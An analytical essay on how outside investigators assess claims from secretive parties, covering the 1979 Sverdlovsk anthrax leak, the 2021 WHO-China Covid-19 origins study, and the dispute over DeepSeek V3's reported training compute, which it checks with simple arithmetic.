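In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (today's Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People usually catch it through the skin when they handle infected animals, and more rarely by eating their meat or breathing in the bacterium's spores. Armies had studied it as a weapon because wind can carry the spores. A 1972 treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, banned such weapons but allowed research on defences, such as vaccines. Sverdlovsk had a military microbiology laboratory, Compound 19.

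In January 1980 *Possev*, a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt, reported that an explosion at a military site had released a cloud of bacteria and killed about a thousand people. American analysts went back over satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit by the defence minister, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001).

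In March the US embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied within days that anthrax had broken out naturally among livestock and that people had caught the intestinal form from illegally sold meat. By then, White House leaks had made the accusation public. The US government rejected the reply, and for six years Soviet officials refused to add much.

The CIA asked Meselson to look at its evidence in 1980. He had campaigned for years against biological weapons and held a security clearance. He doubted the agency's conclusion, partly because it was based mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April 1979 had also noticed nothing unusual.

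### What the physicians told Meselson

Meselson began asking in 1983 to investigate the outbreak. In 1986 he tried again through the secretary-general of the Pugwash conferences and was invited. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) lists four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk to deal with the epidemic. Pyotr Burgasov, a deputy health minister, had directed the response. Vladimir Nikiforov had treated the patients, and Ivan Bezdenezhnykh had traced the source of the infection. Olga Yampolskaya, Nikiforov's assistant, also served as interpreter.

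The Soviet physicians blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. By their account, a wet summer in 1978 left farmers short of fodder, so the authorities let private owners buy a feed supplement made of ground slaughterhouse waste and grain. A plant at Aramil, near Sverdlovsk, failed to sterilize a 29-ton lot, which went on sale on 25 March 1979. Animals began to fall ill on 29 March, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat privately. The physicians said 96 people caught anthrax. Of these, 17 had the skin form and survived, and 79 had the intestinal form, of whom 64 died. The physicians also said they had found the same strain in the feed, the meat and the victims.

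Nikiforov showed 14 colour autopsy photographs, with severe bleeding in the intestines, and gave Meselson one of them. Meselson noted that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged in all cases. He also asked for and received a 1979 report signed by Burgasov, original leaflets warning about uninspected meat, and the names of foreigners who had been in the city. He questioned the estimate that hundreds or even thousands of people had eaten infected meat, writing "how?" beside it.

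On his return he told American officials that the Soviets had not explained the outbreak satisfactorily, but that their story "seemed to hang together". The State Department commented that he had not pursued "tough questions". Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning biologist who went to Moscow the same year, wrote more confidently that the Soviet account was "very likely to be true", according to a 2021 New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald.

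In April 1988 Burgasov and Nikiforov came to the United States with Vladimir Sergiev, a physician who had also investigated the outbreak. They spoke to more than 200 medical scientists and arms-control specialists, some from the government, in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Alexander Langmuir, former chief epidemiologist at the US Centers for Disease Control, moderated. Nikiforov again showed autopsy photographs.

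That September, Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. He thought the American version needed "careful and objective review". If the Soviets kept providing documents, he wrote, they might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". He wanted more evidence, but he plainly expected it to support the Soviet account.

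*How the Russians poisoned their own* (Connor, 1993) quotes a stronger statement from the same article, that there was "no evidence of inhalatory anthrax". The statement comes from Meselson's summary of what the physicians said, so it is unfair to treat it simply as his own finding, though he did not say he doubted it. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. The CIA had meanwhile subtitled its own analysis of the physicians' account "The Deception Continues".

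### Tissue, names and wind

The KGB had taken the hospital records, but Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, two Sverdlovsk pathologists who had carried out autopsies, kept their notes and tissue samples from 42 victims, preserved in paraffin blocks. Grinberg said in 1993 that he had no contact with the security service about the samples.

Russian journalists began to question the meat story in 1990. In February 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President Bush that the cause was an accident at a biological weapons installation. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted that military work was responsible. Yeltsin gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee soon said he doubted the military explanation, so the matter remained unsettled.

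Meselson finally brought a team to the city for two weeks in June 1992, and returned in August 1993. By the time the team arrived, Abramova and Grinberg had already submitted papers to a Russian journal concluding that the victims had inhaled the spores. Two team members, Yampolskaya and the American pathologist David Walker, re-examined the tissue with them. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) reported that all 42 victims had bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes of the chest, which drain the lungs. Only nine had similar damage in the nodes that drain the intestines. Thirty-nine had bleeding in the stomach or intestines, but Meselson (1993) wrote in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that most or all of it probably came from bacteria that had spread through the blood.

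This showed how the victims caught anthrax but not where the spores came from. To find out, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues mapped the victims in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They started with the Russian government's list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate the families. They checked the names against gravestones, autopsy notes and hospital lists, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. They removed three people whose tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They also found 11 survivors.

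They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 patients. They mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April 1979. For 57 of them, that place was in a strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three others lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Of the remaining six, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that could have taken them there.

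The release can be dated to Monday 2 April from wind readings and the movements of five victims who neither lived nor regularly worked in the strip. The five were army reservists who had attended daytime classes at a base next to Compound 19, starting that day. The first patient fell ill on 4 April. From 2 to 4 April, the wind blew along the strip only on the 2nd, when it came from the north between four in the morning and seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings. Six villages where livestock died of anthrax lay on the same line, as far as 50 kilometres from the laboratory.

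The team got the wind readings, taken at the city's airport in 1979, from an archive in Colorado. The Soviets could not have altered these, and American scientists could have used them much earlier if they had known where the victims lived and worked. In 1986 the Soviets told Meselson that about 70% of the cases were in the southern half of the city, which revealed much less than a list of addresses would have.

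The paper does not explain why no victim of inhalation anthrax was younger than 24, and the reason is still unknown. The team probably missed some survivors too. *The sepsis model*, a later review of how inhalation anthrax kills, cites an estimate of about 250 cases and 100 deaths. Neither gap makes contaminated meat a better explanation for a four-kilometre strip of victims.

It was harder to establish what Compound 19 had been doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kilograms, at least 10,000 times as much. A gram might come from research that the treaty allowed, whereas kilograms would suggest production. William Patrick, a veteran of the American biological weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the low estimate. That estimate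 depended on how many spores it takes to kill a person, which the team had to guess from experiments on monkeys, and two sets of experiments gave answers 150 times apart.

Ken Alibek, a defector who had been a deputy head of the Soviet programme, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Wade (1994) wrote in *Armed With Integrity* that it was hard to see why the Soviets would have lied so elaborately about a mere research accident. This is a fair point, although Soviet officials hid many things that were legal. Yeltsin's admission to Bush that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty is better evidence, and both he and Alibek went further on this question than the scientists could.

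Decades later, the tissue samples that had exposed a Soviet understatement also helped to correct an overestimate of Soviet skill. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that geneticists had recovered the bacterium's genome from samples of two victims. Some people in the West had believed that the Sverdlovsk strain was deadlier than normal anthrax, and it took 37 years to disprove this, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

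### Why the account persuaded

Much of the Soviet account was true. Anthrax was common in the region, where the physicians counted 156 outbreaks among animals between 1949 and 1978. Sheep and cattle did die in April 1979, because the wind carried spores to them too. Officials confiscated meat, burned it and printed warnings, and a Soviet journal described the trial of two people who sold infected meat. Contaminated bone meal had caused outbreaks in other countries, and infected sausage apparently killed 27 people in Yaroslavl in 1927. The physicians needed to change only a few facts, such as the date when the animals first fell ill.

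The photographs may well have been genuine too. As Meselson wrote in 1988, it is difficult or impossible to tell inhaled from intestinal anthrax by its symptoms, so the autopsies were the best medical evidence. But a photograph of bleeding intestines could have come from almost any of the 42 victims whose tissue survived, all of whom had inhaled the spores. Pictures of chests would have been more informative, and a count of the findings across all the victims, which Nikiforov's 14 photographs could not provide, would have been better still. Similarly, a foreign scientist who sees only the answers that a laboratory has picked from its AI model's output learns little about what the model usually does.

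Meselson's notes from 1986 mention black, dead lymph nodes throughout the body cavity, "including around the lungs and intestines", but his 1988 article mentions only the nodes that drain the intestines. The damaged chest nodes were a clue that the victim had inhaled anthrax. Meselson was not a pathologist, and a single case would not have proved much, because the infection eventually spreads throughout the body. The clue was still a reason to ask for the other autopsies, and the 1988 article did propose a joint review of them.

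Meselson also could not go to Sverdlovsk, where he might have met Abramova, Grinberg or the victims' families, because the city was closed to foreigners. Instead he met officials from Moscow, and the state decided which of them could talk. He wrote in 1988 that earlier inquiries had lacked Soviet experts "authorized to discuss the outbreak with their professional counterparts". But the government was very unlikely to authorize anyone likely to contradict it. An international team faced a similar problem in Wuhan in 2021, when it depended on its hosts for records.

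The physicians' admissions of failings that embarrassed their country were not good evidence of candour. They said that a state-run feed plant had used dirty wheelbarrows and kept no record of sterilization times, and that veterinary services had supervised badly. These admissions appeared to go against their country's interest, but they did it much less harm than admitting an accident at a military laboratory that might be breaking a treaty would have done.

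The Soviets could truthfully point to some of the weaknesses in the American case. Far fewer than a thousand people had died. The CIA believed the army had handled the epidemic almost alone, but Meselson and colleagues later found that the army had taken little or no part in the medical response. American analysts also thought inhaled anthrax killed within days, so they assumed the later victims must have eaten contaminated meat. In fact, some people fell ill as long as 43 days after breathing in the spores.

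The Reagan administration had also been badly wrong about "yellow rain". It had accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of spraying a toxin, and Meselson helped to show that the samples were the pollen-filled droppings of jungle bees. He therefore had good reason to distrust the same agencies' charge about Sverdlovsk. But the two charges depended on different evidence, so the agencies' mistake about yellow rain had little bearing on whether they were right about Sverdlovsk.

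Meselson's hopes may also have made him more willing to believe the Soviet account. He had worked for the ban on biological weapons since the 1960s, and proof that the Soviet Union had broken it would have been a serious blow. Psychologists have studied this kind of sincere bias in experiments. It can't be the whole explanation, since many of his colleagues, with less at stake, were also persuaded. In 2021 he said that you can take a crazy story and "make it plausible by the way you design it".

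### Who was lying

The physicians' main claims can now be compared with what the investigators found.

| What the physicians said, 1986 to 1988 | What investigators later found |
|---|---|
| All the deaths were from intestinal anthrax | All 42 victims whose tissue survived had inhaled spores |
| The inner surface of the lungs was undamaged in every case | 11 of the 42 had pneumonia where the bacteria had apparently entered |
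| Animals began to fall ill on 29 March | The first confirmed animal cases were on 5 April, three days after the spores escaped |
| No military personnel caught anthrax | Five of the dead were army reservists |

Some local officials lied. Viktor Romanenko, who worked for the city's epidemiological service, has said he knew at once that the disease could not have come from food, because the pattern and timing of the cases pointed to a single release into the air. He and his colleagues still spent months seizing and testing meat. "The task was to defend the honor of the country," he told the New York Times. He does not appear among the physicians who spoke to Meselson.

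The case against those physicians is circumstantial but strong for some of them. Burgasov directed the response, signed the 1979 report and led the 1988 visit. When asked what the military laboratory was for, he said the question should go to the Defence Ministry. He later gave Meselson's team documents on the livestock deaths, which suggests either that he believed his story or that he no longer needed to defend it. Nikiforov spent weeks with the patients in Sverdlovsk, and it is hard to believe that he never learned what the pathologists had found in the victims' chests.

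Bezdenezhnykh and Sergiev had investigated the same outbreak that convinced Romanenko. If they didn't know the truth, they had missed something that was obvious to a local colleague. But some of their results could have misled them. They said they had found anthrax in feed from farms where animals had died, and feed on farms downwind might have contained spores whatever had happened at Aramil. Their tests were also too crude to show that the feed, the meat and the patients all had the same strain.

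Yampolskaya is the most likely to have been deceived. She was a clinician in the intensive care unit and could not have determined from patients' symptoms how they were infected. She also later helped write both of the papers that disproved the account she had translated for Meselson. But she may have doubted that account all along and waited until it was safe to say so.

Yeltsin said that the KGB and the military had lied to him in 1979. This may be true, but he was the region's most senior official at the time, and by 1992 he benefited from blaming a government that no longer existed.

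### Did the early talks help?

Meselson and colleagues trace their 1992 visit to the earlier meetings, after which Meselson kept asking for an invitation. This is plausible, because in 1988 the two sides had agreed to study the tissue, interview survivors and compile data on the cases together, which is close to what the team did four years later. Meselson had met Yampolskaya in Moscow, and Langmuir and two other members of the 1992 team had taken part in the American meetings. An American who had only denounced the Soviet account would probably have found it harder to get an invitation.

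But the talks had produced no visit before the Soviet Union collapsed. Alexander Pashkov, a journalist who investigated the outbreak, said it became known because of "the collapse of the Union." Pashkov had tracked down a retired counterintelligence officer, who told him that a technician at the laboratory had forgotten to replace a safety filter. Abramova and Grinberg had saved the tissue and drawn the right conclusion from it without foreign help. Walker suspected that the authorities let the team in because they expected it to find nothing. The authorities had taken the autopsy reports but overlooked the tissue.

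The pathologists' findings would probably have come out without Meselson's persistence, but the map might never have been made. Families were dying out or moving away, and few people would have had the patience to reconstruct where dozens of victims had spent a Monday 13 years earlier. The map made the accident much harder to dismiss as a rumour, although the Russian Defence Ministry continued to deny it. Meselson published the result even though it contradicted his earlier judgement.

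The early talks also did some harm. After the accident, the Soviet Union built a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which American officials later estimated could make 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. In the late 1980s, respected American scientists were telling Congress and the public that the meat story was probably right. The US government never believed that story, so the scientists' support may not have changed policy much, but it made the Soviet denial more credible than Soviet officials could have.

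Meselson and his colleagues wrote in 1994 that the 1988 meetings had left them thinking that the Soviets had made a plausible case but that more evidence was needed. At the time, Meselson had endorsed the Soviet account less cautiously in print. If he had said in 1988 only that it was plausible and needed more evidence, he would have had the same contacts and the same grounds for asking to see Sverdlovsk.

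## The WHO-China study of the origins of Covid-19, 2021

Foreign scientists investigating how Covid-19 began reached Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first recognised the disease, about a year after the outbreak, whereas Meselson could not visit Sverdlovsk until the Soviet Union had collapsed. They worked under written terms as half of a joint team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. They visited hospitals, markets and a virus laboratory, and signed a report with their hosts.

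Scientists still don't know how the pandemic started. The virus may have passed to people from animals, perhaps through the wildlife trade, or escaped in an accident at one of Wuhan's laboratories. Either origin would have embarrassed China's government, but an accident would have been much worse, and an origin abroad would have suited it best. The Trump administration, criticized for its own handling of the epidemic, had reason to blame China.

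### Terms and members

In May 2020 WHO's member states asked its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to help identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus, thus taking for granted that it came from an animal. WHO sent an advance team to China in July, and the two sides agreed terms of reference dated 31 July (WHO (2020)). Chinese scientists would first do short studies of how the virus began to circulate in Wuhan. An international team would help analyse the results and then plan longer studies with the Chinese scientists.

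According to National Geographic, WHO did not publish the terms until 5 November. Five days later, *U.S. denounces terms for WHO-led inquiry into coronavirus origins* (Nebehay, 2020) reported an American health official's complaint that the terms had not been negotiated openly and differed from what member states had asked for. The US government was hardly neutral, but the terms had already been settled for three months.

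WHO chose ten outside experts and sent the list to China, which replied on 15 October that it had no objection. A host that can object to such a list can influence it without objecting, because the people drawing it up may avoid names they expect the host to refuse. Seven people from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health joined the ten experts, giving the team 17 international and 17 Chinese members. Peter Ben Embarek of WHO and Liang Wannian of Tsinghua University led it together. The joint report (WHO, 2021) describes all 34 members as equals serving in a personal capacity.

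Some team members had a stake in the answer. At least eight of the 17 Chinese members worked for the national, provincial or city Centers for Disease Control (CDCs), which had handled the outbreak. One was an official of the Wuhan CDC, whose laboratory was one of those the team had to assess. The laboratory had moved to a site near the suspected market on 2 December 2019. Peter Daszak, an international member, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that collaborated with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the city's main centre for research on bat coronaviruses. WHO reviewed the international members' declared interests and decided that none would interfere with their work.

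### Four weeks in Wuhan

The two sides held four online meetings between October and December 2020, according to China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021). The international members arrived on 14 January 2021 and spent two weeks in quarantine, talking to their Chinese colleagues by video. For the next two weeks they were under health monitoring, and the team had to arrange every visit in advance. The site visits took seven days, from 29 January to 4 February.

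The schedule left 8 to 10 February for drafting, reviewing and finishing the report. But the team presented its main conclusions at a press conference in Wuhan on 9 February, and the two sides then needed nearly two more months of calls and emails to agree on methods, findings and hypotheses, according to China's National Health Commission's *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021). Because the main conclusions were already public, it would have been awkward for either side to change them during those months.

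### What the visitors could check

The Chinese members and their colleagues did most of the analysis, and the joint report sets out the methods and results as they presented them. One of the most important studies was a search for patients who had Covid-19 before anyone recognised the disease. Staff at 233 Wuhan health institutions went through 76,253 records of fever and respiratory illness from 1 October to 10 December 2019 and picked out 92 possible cases. A panel of six Chinese specialists rejected all 92. In January 2021 Chinese staff took blood from 67 of these patients and found no antibodies to the virus, but the joint team wrote that a test so long after the illness could not rule out infection.

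The annexes (WHO 2021) list three clinical signs of a suspected case: fever or respiratory symptoms, a chest scan typical of Covid-19, and a normal or low white-cell count. A patient needed all three, or two of them plus either a history of possible exposure or a positive antibody test. Three of the four kinds of exposure on the list involved a known case or a community that had reported one, and no cases were known in October 2019. Someone who fell ill that month would therefore usually have needed a chest scan to count, unless people around them were ill too, so the criteria could easily have missed mild early cases. The team recommended a review of the method, but the international members could not repeat the search themselves with looser criteria.

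The team's workplan had called for a list of the possible early cases with details of each, the raw interviews with the first known patients, and raw genetic data. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, told Reuters in February 2021 that the team had requested individual records for the 174 known patients who fell ill in December 2019. He said sharing such records was standard practice in an outbreak investigation, but the Chinese side had provided only a summary. In the joint report, the team instead wrote that it had too little time for a full joint review of the 174 cases, though the two accounts may both be true.

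Other members were happier. Thea Fischer, who led the international epidemiologists, said the team's discussions had "only been based on data and documentation", according to JSChina's *WHO releases report on global tracing of COVID-19 origins* (2021). The annexes also record that the team saw personal details of the 15 patients in clusters.

Summaries can hide errors, as the case of the earliest known patient shows. The team met him on 29 January. He was an accountant with no link to the Huanan seafood market, where many early patients had worked or shopped, and the official date of his first symptoms was 8 December. Later in 2021 the biologist Michael Worobey examined hospital records and an interview with the man, and concluded that he had had a dental problem on 8 December and developed Covid-19 symptoms about eight days later. Daszak accepted the correction and said that doctors had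 given the team the date and the team had not asked the patient. The wrong date had made the market look less important, though correcting it does not show where the outbreak began.

The figures on markets needed the same kind of checking. Of 168 patients whose history was known, 55 had been to the Huanan market and 38 only to other markets. The team's summary called these numbers similar, which made Huanan seem unremarkable, although the annexes show that the 38 had been to about 35 different markets. But until mid-January 2020 the case definition included exposure to the Huanan market, so doctors were more likely to find patients connected with it. With records showing how each patient came to doctors' attention, the team could have begun to separate a real concentration of cases at Huanan from the effect of the definition.

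### Grading the four explanations

The team considered four explanations and graded each on a five-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely", which it described as arbitrary.

| How the virus reached people | Joint grade | Further studies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| From a reservoir such as bats, through another animal | Likely to very likely | Yes |
| Directly from a reservoir animal | Possible to likely | Yes |
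| Through frozen or other food | Possible | Yes |
| Through a laboratory accident | Extremely unlikely | No, apart from routine reviews of laboratories worldwide and following up any new evidence |

The team gave no percentages with its likelihood grades, and the report does not show how far individual members disagreed. The team also treated missing evidence inconsistently. It rated spread through an intermediate animal the most likely origin, although Chinese scientists had tested more than 80,000 animal samples without finding the virus. But it treated the lack of any laboratory record of a closely related virus as strong evidence against an accident. Past experience partly justifies the difference, since SARS, a related disease, had reached people through animals in 2002.

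That argument supports the frozen food explanation much less. The team wrote that infection from imported frozen goods would have been "extraordinary" in 2019, when the virus was not circulating widely, but still rated it two steps more likely than a laboratory accident. Frozen food was also the explanation that could most easily place the origin outside China.

The case against an accident relied largely on what the laboratories reported about themselves. When the team visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology on 3 February, staff said that they had cultured only three SARS-like viruses, none closely related to the new one. They also said that all staff had tested negative for antibodies and that annual outside audits had found no problems. The workplan had called for access to databases of virus samples. The institute said it had taken its own spreadsheet offline after more than 3,000 cyberattacks,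 and the summary of the visit records no offer to show it to the team. All of these statements may be true, but the institute would have had reason to make them even if they were false, and the team was not there to audit its records.

### The wording on laboratories

In a documentary shown by the Danish broadcaster TV 2 in August 2021, Ben Embarek said the Chinese members at first did not want the report to mention laboratories at all, and that the two sides were still arguing 48 hours before the end of the mission. His Chinese counterpart then accepted a mention, on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of the laboratory hypothesis. Ben Embarek said the team had chosen the grade "extremely unlikely", and that it did not mean impossible. He later told the Washington Post that English-language reports had mistranslated him, but did not explain how.

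This is one man's recollection, but it fits the report, in which the laboratory hypothesis is the only one without studies of its own. If he is right, the deal weakened the grade as evidence, because readers cannot tell how far "extremely unlikely" was the members' estimate and how far it was a condition of including the subject. Chinese officials kept quoting the phrase for years as the finding of an international scientific team.

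### Reception and the later advisory group

When WHO released the report on 30 March 2021, Tedros told member states that the team had described difficulty getting raw data, and that the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation. "All hypotheses remain on the table," he said in a statement republished by WOAH, the animal health organisation. The United States and 13 other governments, including Britain, Japan and Australia, said in a joint statement that the study had been significantly delayed and had lacked complete, original data and samples.

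China replied that it had cooperated fully. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Liang told European diplomats that China had taken the lead in the joint study despite the pressure of controlling the epidemic at home. He also said that foreign and Chinese members had seen the same data in Wuhan, although Chinese law did not allow some of it to be copied or taken away. Even on this account, the foreign members could not analyse that data independently afterwards.

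In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of Wuhan laboratories. China's deputy health minister, Zeng Yixin, rejected it, and the follow-up studies set out in the terms of reference never took place as planned.

Chinese scientists also held back data relevant to the animal hypothesis, so Chinese secrecy should not be treated as a sign of a laboratory accident. In early 2023 they uploaded genetic data from swabs taken in the Huanan market three years earlier. Foreign scientists found raccoon dog DNA in some of the samples that contained the virus. Raccoon dogs can catch the virus, though the DNA does not prove that these animals were infected. Tedros said China could and should have shared the data in 2020.

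In November 2021 WHO appointed a new group of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), which did not need to agree its text with a Chinese half. The group published its report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, in June 2025. It found that most of the available evidence supports a jump from animals to people but could not rule out a laboratory accident, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. WHO still wanted China to share hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions in its laboratories, according to MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025). One member of the group resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked to have their names removed from the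 report.

In February 2026, 23 of the original 27 members restated the conclusion in *Nature* (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026, *COVID's origins*). Four of them, including Fischer, had been in the Wuhan team in 2021 and had endorsed its judgement that a laboratory origin was "extremely unlikely". They now supported a more cautious statement about laboratories, although China had still not supplied the data that might have changed anyone's mind either way.

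### What the study could and could not show

The 2021 study did establish some useful facts. Deaths rose steeply in Wuhan in the third week of January 2020, and in the rest of Hubei province one to two weeks later, so the virus was probably widespread in the city by the first week of January and spread outwards from there. Genetic sequences, many of them in an international database, suggested that the known strains shared an ancestor, which most estimates dated to between mid-November and early December 2019. Of 923 environmental samples from the Huanan market, 73 contained the virus. The team also listed evidence that nobody had yet examined. For example, the Wuhan Blood Centre took small samples from about 200,000 donations a year and kept them for two years, and the team recommended testing those from late 2019.

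These findings are compatible with either main hypothesis. The grade for a laboratory accident was meant to help decide between them, but the team's method made that almost impossible. The team relied on the laboratories' own assurances, without an audit or the raw patient records, and both sides had to accept the text. A study done this way could have produced much the same report even if there had been an accident. If there was no accident, the method still gave sceptics good reason to ignore a verdict in the Wuhan Institute of Virology's favour.

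## Claims about Chinese chips and training costs, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can check a published AI model better than the team in Wuhan could check the laboratories there, because they can use the model to help estimate how much computing went into it. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a model called V3 and reported training it on surprisingly few chips. People argued about this for months, although anyone could have checked much of the claim with simple arithmetic.

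### What DeepSeek claimed

DeepSeek trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nvidia made the H800 for China as a version of its flagship H100, with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. The United States restricted exports of the H100 in October 2022 and of the H800 a year later, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*. DeepSeek could therefore have bought H800s legally between those dates.

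DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips for V3's final training run would have cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. DeepSeek wrote in the same passage that it had left out earlier research and experiments. The estimate also excludes salaries, the price of the chips themselves, and the later work on R1, which DeepSeek built from V3.

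When V3 appeared, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million (Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*). That was a fair reading of the cost of the final run. But after R1 came out, many commentators compared the $6 million with American companies' total spending, which runs to billions. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

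### Who disputed the figure

Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that sold training data to American laboratories, told CNBC that January that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. He gave no evidence, and said DeepSeek could not talk about the chips because of US export controls.

A week later Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) published a more careful estimate in *DeepSeek Debates*, for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the much weaker H20. They thought about 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021, before any restrictions. Counting these, heise online's *DeepSeek* gives SemiAnalysis's total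 as about 60,000. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers had cost $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. They did not show how they had counted the chips, and referred readers who wanted more detail to a product SemiAnalysis sells.

Patel and colleagues said V3's total cost was not $6 million, but DeepSeek had never claimed it was. The more serious disagreement was about H100s, which DeepSeek could not legally have imported after October 2022. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of them. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s.

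DeepSeek gained prestige, users and recruits by reporting a low training cost, and avoided legal trouble by naming only chips that it could have bought lawfully. It had less need to impress investors, since High-Flyer provided all its funding. Wang's customers were DeepSeek's competitors, and he was urging Washington to spend more on AI. SemiAnalysis had subscribers who wanted to know whether to worry about Nvidia. An official who defends export controls would rather attribute a good Chinese model to smuggling than to ingenuity. Nvidia would have been in trouble if its H100s had reached DeepSeek.

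The low figure also suggested that the export controls had failed, which would have suited a company that wanted them lifted. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said the company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money. He may have been giving his honest opinion or making the usual case for relaxing the controls.

### Checking the final run

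A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chips perform about six operations for every parameter in use. Two of these (a multiplication and an addition) go into predicting the next token, and four into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but because of its design, known as a mixture of experts, it uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about

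6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The 2.664 million hours of pre-training are about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Each chip must therefore have performed

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (9.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

or 340 trillion. The H800's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek used both kinds, so its chips ran at about 35% of the first peak or 17% of the second. Chips in a large training run fall well short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. If the answer had come out above 100%, DeepSeek's claim would have been impossible.

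*What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, arrives at 23% of the 8-bit peak because it assumes a slower version of the H800 than the one DeepSeek used. Its author thought DeepSeek's reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this kind, and found "no evidence they are underreporting costs".

For comparison, Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens in 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, which compute at the same speed as H800s. That is 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used for V3. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also 11 times as many as V3's 37 billion. Each of Meta's chips therefore did about as much work per hour as each of DeepSeek's, and nearly all of DeepSeek's saving came from using fewer parameters per token.

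DeepSeek's own figures are also consistent with each other. Five months after the V3 report, its engineers published a paper on their hardware, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). It gives about 250 billion operations per token, somewhat more than the 222 billion in the simple formula, and a speed of 385 trillion operations per second for each chip. Multiplying 250 billion by 14.8 trillion tokens and dividing by the chip-seconds in the V3 report gives 386 trillion. Someone careful could have fabricated figures that agree, but an exaggeration made for publicity would probably have failed this test.

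The check does rely on DeepSeek for some of the numbers.

| Number in the calculation | Value | Can outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use for each token | 37 billion | Yes, from the published model |
| Peak speed of the chip | 989 trillion operations a second | Yes, from Nvidia's specifications |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | No, though the number is ordinary |
| Chip-hours of pre-training | 2.664 million | No |

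DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3 seems ordinary, partly because it is close to Meta's 15 trillion. It is also close to the 13.4 trillion given by a common rule of thumb, 20 training tokens for each parameter. The rule is weaker support than it looks, because it was worked out for models that, unlike V3, use all their parameters at once. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training costs to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's total of 2.8 million.

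If DeepSeek had secretly used three times as much text in the same hours, its chips would have had to work three times as fast as Meta's. It could have understated both the text and the hours by the same proportion without changing the implied chip speed. But even if both were twice as large as reported, renting the chips would have cost about $11 million, which is still very little by the standards of American laboratories.

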